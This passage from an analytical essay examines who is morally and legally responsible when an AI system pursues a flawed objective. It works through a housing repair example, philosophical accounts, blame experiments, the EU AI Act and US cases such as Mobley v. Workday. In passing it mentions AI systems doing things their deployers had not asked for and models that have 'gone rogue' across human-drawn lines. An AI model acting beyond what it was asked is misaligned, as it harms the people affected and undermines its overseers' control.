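Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are at least four kinds of responsibility gap, some with organisational or legal causes, and that they can arise even with systems that don't learn. In a culpability gap, the kind Matthias had in mind, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain what happened or their own part in it. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from the institutions that act on their behalf. In an active responsibility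 gap, people don't recognise, or can't carry out, their duty to prevent harm.

The damp bedroom clearly involves the last kind. Even before the child fell ill, nobody thought it was their job to ask whether quick closures still meant good repairs. There may also be a culpability gap, but that is less clear, because people can sometimes be to blame for not doing a job that nobody had assigned to them.

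Other philosophers doubt that there are culpability gaps. Daniel Tigard argues that our ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs argues that nobody has properly specified when a gap would arise, and that its supposed harms are exaggerated. Another common argument is that people are responsible for the results of their earlier choices. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) illustrate this in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* with a drunk driver, who may have no control at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility we trace back to the decision to drink.

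Tracing only works if it reaches a moment when somebody had both control and foresight. The drunk driver knew the risk while still sober, but the committee had no comparable knowledge fifteen years ago, so tracing the harm back to the original target leads to people who chose reasonably. Tracing works better if it stops at the purchase of the AI system, which removed most of the officers' discretion and so made the target far more powerful. Before the purchase, the head of housing could have asked what the system would do when the quickest job was the wrong one. On this account, the head of housing is at least partly to blame, even though nobody had complained.

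We can change the case to remove that fault too. Suppose the head of housing did ask, and paid a surveyor to revisit 200 repainted walls. The previous two winters happened to be unusually dry, and nearly all the walls were sound. The head of housing then bought the system on good evidence, but the child still fell ill. It is hard to blame anyone for that first winter. Matthias describes a similar case with no learning machine, in which a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost, as it often does through taxes and insurance.

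An error in the decision frame can therefore be nobody's fault. Some philosophers would call this blameless harm instead of a responsibility gap, but the name makes no difference to the tenant. The office has this excuse only for the first winter, because by the second it knows about the damp.

### Can the office be at fault if none of its staff is?

Perhaps the office itself is to blame, rather than any person in it. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this possibility in *Group Agency* (2011). They start from the fact that a group's decisions can differ from its members' views. Suppose three managers must decide whether to use the repair system, and they agree to use it if the average is a fair measure of good repairs and the system will lower it.

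| Manager | Is the average a fair measure? | Will the system lower it? | Should the office use the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the office votes on the two questions and applies its rule, it adopts the system, even though two of the three managers think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can have judgments of its own. They hold that such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgment about that choice from the evidence, and controls what it does.

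The housing office meets these conditions. It had the repair records, could have compared them with later complaints, and controlled the contract. It can be at fault even if each manager voted honestly, for example because it had no procedure for reviewing old targets. Group responsibility is therefore a good answer to who owes the family an apology, a dry wall and compensation.

Holding the office responsible only partly settles who is to blame. Somebody designed the procedure, or noticed its weakness and said nothing, and officials may be comfortable letting "the office" take the criticism. List and Pettit do not think a group's responsibility cancels that of its members. When the office is at fault, it still makes sense to ask what each manager knew.

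Another collective answer mostly sets blame aside. In writing about shared responsibility for the use of AI, Buddeberg (2026) draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who take part in a process that produces injustice share a duty to change it, even if none of them did anything blameworthy. That would give the committee's successors, the builder and the officer a reason to act now without settling who was at fault in November. But each person can easily leave a shared duty to the others, a weakness already seen in the original case.

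### The case for welcoming some gaps

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring see some value in responsibility gaps, if they exist. They imagine a government that can use either human officials or an AI system to decide who receives financial aid, and both make the same number and kinds of errors. When an official wrongly refuses someone, the applicant loses money, but the official is also worse off, because they are responsible for a wrong and may face guilt or punishment. If the AI system makes the same error and nobody is responsible, the applicant is no worse off than if an official had made it, and there is one fewer wrongdoer.

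They think not being responsible for a wrong benefits a person even if nobody ever finds out about it. In their example, Anna and Dora are badly hurt in a fight that one of them started. The security footage is corrupted and neither can remember what happened. Anna's parent still has reason to hope that Anna didn't start it, which suggests that being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person in itself.

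This does count in favour of sparing the repairs officer. But Munch and colleagues offer it as only one of several reasons, and say it is compatible with avoiding gaps in most real cases. It also depends on equal accuracy, whereas the invented repair system more than doubled the number of wrong closures. And when the error is in the frame, removing the officials often just moves the wrong to whoever chose the frame, where one careless decision can affect hundreds of tenants.

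Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that responsibility gaps threaten anything we ought to care about. On this view, the practice of blaming people was flawed before AI. John Danaher has worried that the public will lose trust in the law if a serious harm leaves nobody to punish. According to Gogoshin, Königs replies that sanctions designed to prevent future harm can satisfy the public's wish for justice.

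Much of what the family in the damp flat needs fits this approach. They need a surveyor, compensation, and a better target before next winter, and none of these requires finding someone to blame. But Gogoshin also describes Daniel Dennett's argument that the threat of penalties keeps mostly rational people behaving well. If nobody ever has to answer for an inherited target, the next head of housing has less reason to examine one.

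### Who has to own the frame?

Some recent writers focus more on how institutions stop anyone from being responsible before a harm occurs than on what happens afterwards. Elden claims that optimisation-driven administration prevents responsibility from arising. In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) takes the milder position that algorithmic governance changes the conditions under which people can exercise responsibility but does not eliminate it.

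The milder position fits the damp bedroom case better, because the committee that chose the target and the head of housing who signed the contract to automate it both had a chance to think about what they were doing. Elden's claim is more plausible for a project like CarCorp's, where the target emerged from a series of attempts to tidy up the data. Even there, the analysts who proposed the credit-score cut-off could have been asked to defend it.

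Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that blaming an AI model hides the people behind it. The essay is mainly about the safety frameworks that AI companies write for their most capable models. Singhal argues that these frameworks treat the model as solely responsible for its failures, although its judgment comes from the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs, wrote its principles and set its safety thresholds. Singhal calls this the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the blame falls on the machine instead of the people.

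For Singhal, a model that has "gone rogue" has crossed a line that people drew. The repair system never crossed its line, so the term doesn't apply, and the only thing left to question is where the office drew it. Singhal's suggestion that incident reports record who decided, as well as what the model did, would therefore be useful to the tenant. But if investigators trace responsibility through everyone who contributed to a model's training data, they will recreate the problem of many hands on a much larger scale. Singhal sensibly limits people's responsibility according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

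The closest match to a frame error is in *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), an essay by an independent researcher who also founded an AI company. Walton imagines a recruiter who uses a system trained to predict which applicants will be "high performers". The recruiter can overrule it at any time, and the firm can always say who approved a decision, so there are people to hold responsible. But the software came with a definition of merit, and nobody ever decided that it was the right one for this job. Walton calls this an answerability gap.

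Under Walton's remedy, somebody must exercise judgment in choosing a system's purposes and the standards its outputs must meet, and then in checking, accepting and finalizing each output. An institution may adopt a standard that others wrote, but it must do so deliberately, and buying a product that happens to contain one doesn't count. By this test, the head of housing is at fault for not deciding whether the target still suited the office's repairs before copying it into a contract.

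Ownership does not make a frame correct. Walton accepts that people can choose a bad frame despite taking care, or end up with a good one that nobody chose. In the version of the case with the surveyor and the dry winters, the head of housing owned the decision and the child still fell ill. Ownership still helps because the tenant has someone who must give reasons and can change the target, and a new head of housing knows whose reasoning to check.

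Walton also predicts that when nobody owns the frame, blame will "run downhill" to the most junior and replaceable person involved. Walton argues for this but offers no measurements. Experiments on public blame partly test the prediction.

### Whom the public blames

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 1,153 people in the United States read short stories about AI decisions and rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and the organisation using it each deserved. In the first study, 209 participants read about a company's AI system rejecting a woman for a programming job. When the story included no reason for the rejection, average blame was 3.25 for the system, 3.51 for the developer and 3.91 for the company. When the system's stated reason was that she was a woman, average blame rose to 5.25 for the developer and 5.07 for the company,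 but hardly changed for the system, at 3.18.

In the other two studies, with 406 and 538 participants, a hospital's system classified an emergency patient as non-critical. After eight hours, the patient either saw a doctor and got a prescription, or died.

| Study and outcome | AI system | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, patient treated | 3.15 | 4.16 | 4.40 |
| Second study, patient died | 3.75 | 4.63 | 5.16 |
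| Third study, patient treated | 2.74 | 4.02 | 4.35 |
| Third study, patient died | 3.54 | 4.47 | 5.17 |

Participants blamed the hospital most, but they also blamed the developer heavily. They did not treat blame as a fixed amount to divide. This is weak evidence against Walton's prediction, because the stories included no junior staff member to blame.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American participants to act as jurors in two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. Participants split 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself. About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person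 and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

Suppose a participant first gives the victim 10 percent of the blame, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the AI's share belongs to the deployer, removing the AI should change the division to 10, 55 and 35. By that standard, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 73 percent of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI. But a participant might instead scale up the remaining shares, to about 12, 47 and 41. After allowing for this, the researchers found leakage in 27 percent of responses. One participant who began with exactly these shares ended with 25 for the victim, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the user, more than doubling the victim's share and reducing the deployer's.

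This is better evidence for blame shifting downward, although that happened in only about a quarter of the relevant responses by the stricter measure. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some of the answers might have changed anyway. In most of the scenarios, the AI system did something its deployer had not asked for.

How much people blame one party also depends on who else is involved. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the chain of events lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

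These results can help predict how the public will react to a harm, but they don't establish who deserves the blame. Munch and colleagues distinguish being responsible from being held responsible, and surveys can measure only the second. The hospital in Lima and colleagues' stories behaved the same way whether the patient lived or died, yet its score was about 0.8 points higher after a death. Some philosophers think outcomes can affect how much blame a person deserves, but a death can't show that the hospital had been more careless beforehand. Participants also disagreed about whether a machine can be blamed at all, and a majority vote would not settle that.

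None of these stories describes how anyone chose the system's target. If a newspaper report on the damp bedroom mentions only the software, the officer and the tenant, readers will have to divide the blame among those three.

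## Whom does the law hold liable for a flawed objective?

Unlike newspaper readers, a court can assign blame only if it finds a duty that somebody owed and broke. In every area of law, a frame error therefore raises the question of whether anyone has breached a duty if the system did exactly what its owner set it to do.

The simplest answer for the damp bedroom is that a landlord who must keep a home in repair breaks that duty if the wall stays wet, whatever software booked the repaint. Since October 2025, social landlords in England have also had to investigate dangerous damp and mould within fixed deadlines. An office whose only options are a quick repaint or a forty-day survey would struggle to comply.

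Many people affected by an AI system have no legal right to a particular result. No employer owes an applicant a job, and a hospital may not owe a patient a place in an extra-care programme. In these cases, the law mostly regulates how the institution decides, and an institution can follow many of those rules while using a flawed target.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, calls the builder of an AI system the provider. This is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to high-risk systems. These include many of the systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and those used to decide who qualifies for essential public benefits.

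The Act divides responsibility based on a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. The provider must assess the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The deployer must follow the instructions.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
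| Article 10 | Provider | Examine the assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Document the main design choices, including what the system is designed to optimise for |
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can interpret, override and stop it |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff with authority, and monitor the system |
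| Article 27 | Public bodies, private suppliers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Before first use, assess whom the system might harm and plan what to do if it does |

Annex IV comes closest to addressing the target variable. Had it applied to the manufacturer of the American health algorithm, the manufacturer would have had to record that the tool was meant to find patients with complex needs and that it was optimised for predicted spending. A reader could then have asked whether spending was a good measure of need. But a provider can meet the documentation duty by accurately recording a bad target. The provider's separate duty to manage risks covers health, safety and fundamental rights, so it might never have to examine a target that only wastes tenants' time.

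Article 14 helps the staff member who signs off an output but gives them no power over the objective. Under Article 26, if a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. A deployer can therefore breach this duty even if the system works perfectly.

However, the deployer needs some reason to suspect a problem. It must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, and if those mention only closing times, the office may check only closing times. The Article 27 assessment is better timed because it comes before anyone has been harmed. It doesn't expressly require the deployer to consider whether the target serves the institution's purpose, but describing the likely harms honestly would be hard without doing so.

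Two of the clearest frame errors, Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's fraud rules, would probably fall outside the Act altogether. Its definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A repair system in an EU city might escape the Act's high-risk rules because it schedules work for existing tenants and doesn't decide who qualifies for a service.

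### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If a housing office buys a general chatbot and uses it to decide who qualifies for emergency housing, the office, not the chatbot company, must assess the risks and document what the system optimises for. This seems fair, because the office chose the purpose.

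The rule works less well when a deployer changes only the target. A modification is substantial only if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. Suppose a hiring product lets employers choose between predicting sales and predicting how long a person will stay, and an employer chooses the second. The provider planned for that choice, so the employer probably remains a deployer. It doesn't have to write a technical file explaining why it judges candidates by how long they will stay. The provider has to document the two options, but not this employer's reasons for choosing one.

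*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, added a duty to warn in July 2026. When a deployer or another company becomes the new provider of a system, the original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes if the new provider needs that information to comply. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A deployer that stays within the intended purpose gets the provider's instructions but not this additional information.

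### What the 2026 amendment postponed

None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk as well as Articles 14, 25, 26 and 27. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

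An exemption for older systems could have a longer effect. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only once somebody significantly changes its design. Selling a single unit before the start date exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the amendment sets no such deadline for private companies. Replacing a bad target might well count as a significant design change. If so, a company that corrects its frame takes on the full set of duties, which it could have avoided by leaving the frame alone.

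The amendment makes some frame errors easier to find by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect certain harmful biases. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have found the racial gap in the health algorithm without knowing patients' race. But the European Union expressly added that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

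### Can a product that works as specified be defective?

Authorities can fine companies under the AI Act, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. Victims have to seek it under other laws, such as the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

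A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Meeting the specification is not a defence in itself. A car built exactly to a dangerous design is still defective. Courts also consider the product's instructions and foreseeable uses. A builder that sold a repair system whose fixed target was closing repairs quickly might lose a product liability case, because it could have foreseen that hidden damp would make someone ill.

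If the office chose the target, the builder has a good argument that the product was sound and the office used it badly. People expect a safe home from their landlord, but they may expect scheduling software only to book the jobs its owner has chosen. The directive also protects the maker of a component if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. This rule could often protect the supplier of a general language model.

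A frame error is also harder to prove than a malfunction. Courts must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, but a system that faithfully carries out a flawed frame does not malfunction. They must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent that kind of harm. Claimants have fewer such requirements to rely on because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed. A court can still presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

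Even a claimant who proves a defect can recover only certain losses. If the harms described earlier had happened in the EU, the directive would treat them as follows.

| Harm | Kind of loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A child becomes ill from mould | Personal injury | Yes |
| Mould ruins a tenant's bed | Damage to private property | Yes |
| A waiter receives a false debt of $2,860 | Purely financial loss | No |
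| An algorithm rejects an applicant because of race | Discrimination and lost earnings | No |

The directive covers medically recognised injury to mental health, so the waiter might have a claim if the debt caused diagnosed depression, but the debt alone would not be enough.

The housing office is not a manufacturer under the directive unless it substantially modifies the product. A tenant who wants compensation from the office must rely on national law and often has to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The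 proposal could have helped a tenant link the office's poor monitoring to the repaint, but the tenant would still have had to show a breach of duty, and choosing a poor target would not necessarily have counted as one.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

Under American employment law, courts examine the frame more directly, at least where it harms a protected group. An employer can break the law, even unintentionally, by using a selection method that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, which is known as disparate impact. Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, then requires the employer to show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer whose model favoured people who resembled its current staff would have to show that this resemblance mattered to the work. An employer would not break this rule by using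 a useless target that harmed everyone equally.

Title VII also applies to an employer's "agent", and *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can be one. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. According to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024), one weakness was that Mobley had not stated whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms, or both. He amended the complaint, and in July 2024 Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. *Algorithm as Agent*, by the legal scholar Chang, quotes her central reasoning that, on the facts alleged, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending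 some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

Lin also wanted to close a loophole. If vendors could never be agents, a software company could escape liability for a discriminatory screening process that an employer had handed to it. But a spreadsheet company takes no part in deciding whom to hire, so it does not become an agent just because an employer uses its software to filter out older applicants, as Law and the Workplace (2024) reported in its summary of the ruling.

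Under this test, a vendor that faithfully applies the employer's own criteria is probably not an agent, so only the employer is liable for them. A vendor that supplies the criteria can be sued. This distinction fits the moral argument that a builder's share of the blame depends on its control over the frame. But the test could exempt a builder that only codes its client's rules, even if it knows they do harm.

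Software that only makes recommendations is a harder case. Chang argues that the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations. That test may not be enough on its own, because professionals in the European Commission's hiring experiment who often ignored the AI's grades still ended up favouring men. Chang partly anticipates this, arguing that a recommendation that predictably steers a protected group towards rejection can create liability even when a recruiter makes the final decision.

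In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Workday has disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In 2026 the court allowed claims that the software screens people out through indirect signs of disability, such as medical leave, but dismissed one plaintiff's race claim, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The court also kept claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there, Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

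Workday is trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not.

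That comparison is relevant to whether the AI caused a particular rejection. But it covers only applicants who were unsuccessful at both kinds of employer, so it doesn't show that the features made no difference to rejection rates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was an agent.

The age claim has a separate weakness. Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have ruled the same way. The California court has so far disagreed, and in March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal on that question.

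In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also removed its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the case against vendors still holds because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", not on the guidance. An appeal court could reject that argument, but private plaintiffs do not need the government's support to sue under Title VII.

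### Challenges to public agencies' automated rules

Unlike private employers, public agencies have a constitutional duty to follow fair procedures before they take away someone's benefits or job. American courts have often been more willing to examine those procedures than to decide whether an agency chose a sensible objective.

In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a claim of unfair procedure because they had no way to check the EVAAS scores that could get them fired. The judge rejected their argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to use at all, because the Constitution required only a rational connection between the measure and the district's goal, and even a crude measure can meet that standard. The district could therefore be liable for keeping the calculation secret, but not for choosing students' progress as its target.

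In Arkansas, disabled people challenged an algorithm that set their hours of home care. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against it in 2017 because the agency had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. The duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments is one of the few legal duties that expose a decision frame before anyone applies it. But an agency that follows the procedure can still adopt the same rule.

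Courts sometimes reject the formula itself. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho ruled against a tool that set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, because its data was so unreliable that the results were arbitrary. A formula built on good data but aimed at the wrong goal would be harder to challenge this way. Robodebt's opponents in Australia had a simpler argument, because income averaging contradicted the statute and they did not need to prove that it was bad policy.

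### State laws for developers and deployers

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's uses and limitations, and deployers had to state the system's purpose and assess its impact each year. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one due to start in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies more on notices, explanations and human review.

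Human review is a weaker remedy for a flawed decision frame than an impact assessment, because the reviewer usually applies the same criteria as the system. The annual assessment would at least have required the deployer to state the system's purpose in writing.

New York City requires employers to obtain bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but they do not have to show that the tool's target is related to good work.

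California's civil rights regulations now define an employer's agent to include someone who performs the employer's traditional functions through an automated system. This definition is close to Lin's reasoning, so a vendor may face similar liability in California even if a federal appeals court rejects her view.

Other laws stop defendants from blaming the AI. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that California has applied this rule since January 2026 to defendants who built, changed or deployed an AI system. Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. These laws matter most when an institution claims that its software behaved unpredictably. In a frame error, the software did what the institution asked, and a claimant still has to show that the request was unlawful.

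### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

Companies also argue that people should check an AI's output for themselves. A regional court in Munich rejected that argument on 28 May 2026, in a case where Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court issued an interim order against Google and held it directly liable for the false statements.

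The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that a German court treated the AI Overviews as Google's own content and rejected Google's defence that readers could check the results and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management, so a higher court may rule differently.

The false summaries were output errors, so the ruling does not settle who is liable for a flawed objective. But the court's treatment of the defence is relevant to frame errors. The publishers were harmed, and they could not control whether a stranger checked the summary. A tenant is in a similar position when an office replies that the repairs officer could have checked the wall.

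By contrast, in the 2025 American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a man. The journalist had asked the question and recognised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false. A person's ability to check an answer may therefore matter when that person does check it and nobody else is misled. Pointing to that ability is a weaker defence for a company that shows its summaries to the public.

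The security expert Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. If companies were liable for their employees' mistakes but not for their AI's, they would have a reason to replace employees with AI to avoid liability. Schneier cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own promises, and lost. Under this principle, the tenant could hold whoever deployed the repair system liable for what it did, but would still need a rule that makes the repaint a wrong.

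### Who holds the evidence

The organisation that owes a legal duty often lacks the evidence to show whether it met that duty. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, describes how companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a result. Different suppliers may hold those details. A lender might have to explain why it refused a loan without knowing which version of a model scored the applicant.

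The most useful evidence of a frame error is usually the objective, the reasons for choosing it and what happened to people afterwards. Under the AI Act, the provider keeps the file that records what a system optimises for and must show it to the authorities on request. The deployer receives instructions for use but not necessarily the file, and a tenant has no general right to see it. The European Union's amendment lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain such documents through the market regulator, which could help if one of them takes up the tenant's case.

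The Act also requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the office repaints the damp wall every two months and deletes each log after six months, the logs at the end of the year would include only about three of that year's six repaints. The office may have other repair records, but no single entry in them would show that the wall is repainted repeatedly.

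The revised Product Liability Directive requires EU countries to let courts order companies to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. This applies only to the kinds of loss the directive covers, so a person assigned a false debt must rely on national rules. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped in such cases.

Even when a company hands over its data, the important part may be missing. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. Employers or other records might supply applicants' ages, but the plaintiffs would have to match them to the right applications. In the nH Predict case, UnitedHealth Group must hand over review-board records. These may be more useful than the tool's source code for investigating a frame error, since meeting minutes are more likely than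 code to record why someone chose a target.

### How contracts shift the loss

The party a court holds liable may not be the one that ends up paying. Vendors and their clients sign contracts that cap what one can recover from the other, or that require one to cover the other's losses (an indemnity). Chang notes that Workday negotiates such terms with its more than ten thousand business customers.

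Suppose a court orders the housing office to pay a tenant €20,000, and the builder was equally at fault. Without a special contract term, the office might recover €10,000 from the builder. If the contract caps the builder's liability at its yearly fee of €4,000, the office recovers only that and bears the other €16,000. The tenant receives €20,000 either way, as long as the office can pay.

The contract does not bind the tenant, who never signed it. Such terms do not bind regulators either, according to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that PYMNTS summarises. For example, *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You* (Barilone, 2026) warns that American mortgage companies remain responsible when a vendor's AI makes an error. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, though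 a manufacturer that pays may still be able to recover money from its client.

An office that insists on its own target could fairly agree to cover the builder's losses from that choice, and Chang argues that businesses can settle how to divide such losses through negotiation. But a small council may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms. If those terms make every client pay for frame errors, the builder has less financial reason to investigate the 300 failed repaints that only it can see across its 50 clients.

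## How should the duty to review the frame be divided?

A contract can settle who pays for 300 failed repaints, but the tenants would be better off if someone had noticed the pattern after 30. A duty to review the frame makes someone responsible for noticing such patterns. How the builder, the housing office, its staff and outsiders should divide that duty depends partly on what the review involves.

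### What a frame review examines

A frame review evaluates whether an institution has set up a decision sensibly, not how well people or software carry it out. For the housing office, it would cover at least six points.

| Part of the frame | Question for the housing office |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the office want quick repairs, or dry and safe homes? |
| Target variable | Do requests that close quickly stay closed? |
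| Options left out | Why is there nothing between a three-day repaint and a forty-day survey? |
| Burden of proof | Must the tenant show that a repaint will fail, or must the office show that it will last? |
| Thresholds | How many reports from one address should lead to a survey? |
| Stopping conditions | What results would make the office suspend the system or change its target? |

Starting with the purpose leaves room for other ways of serving it. This fits Nutt's finding that decisions lasted better when they set an objective and left the means open than when they started from a ready-made idea. The missing option may not involve software. Liu and colleagues note that institutions often use predictions to ration a scarce resource when increasing the supply might serve their goals better. If a second surveyor cut the wait from forty days to fifteen, the office would have less reason to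 avoid surveys.

Accuracy tests and bias audits cover none of these points because both usually take the target as given, so a system can pass both even when its target is wrong.

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline went through a good deal of this kind of review. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about three American public systems, including the county's risk score. The county's 2017 ethical review said it was hard to imagine "an ethical argument against use of the most accurate predictive instrument". That is a good argument if the tool predicts the right thing. But according to Pandey and Saxena, the review never addressed whether signs of poverty should count towards a family's risk. A 2024 evaluation covered accuracy and racial disparities, but not that question.

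The county also held six meetings about the project. The outsiders it consulted included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, but none of the documents mentions families who receive scores taking part. Pandey and Saxena interpret official texts, so they can't tell what people said in the meetings if nobody wrote it down. Their reading still shows how four years of preparation can leave a system's premise untested.

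### Checking the target

Courts that use the COMPAS tool want to know how risky it is to release a defendant before trial, but the tool predicts re-arrest or failure to appear (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, *Against Predictive Optimization*, 2023).

Social scientists ask whether a measure is valid, meaning roughly that it captures what it is supposed to capture. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, turn this idea into questions about whether anyone should build a particular predictor. The housing office could check its own target in four steps:

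1. Describe a good repair without mentioning any data the office already holds, for example "the wall is dry and stays dry".
2. Measure that directly for a sample of closed requests, by sending someone with a damp meter.
3. Compare the results with the target, separately for each kind of repair and each group of tenants.
4. Ask how staff, contractors and tenants would behave if they cared only about the target.

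Suppose the office revisits 100 lock repairs and 100 repainted walls, all closed on time. If 96 locks still work but only 70 walls are dry, closing jobs on time is a reasonable target for lock repairs but a poor one for damp. The success rate across all 200 jobs would be 83 percent, which might not worry anyone.

Sometimes several targets survive such a check. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, offer a way to measure how much the choice among them matters to individuals. An institution with κ places to give out trains a model for each defensible target, ranks everyone under each model, and gives the places to the top κ. A person is "flippable" if switching models changes whether they get a place. The share of flippable people is

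A = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[Topᵢ(h) ≠ Topᵢ(h₀)]

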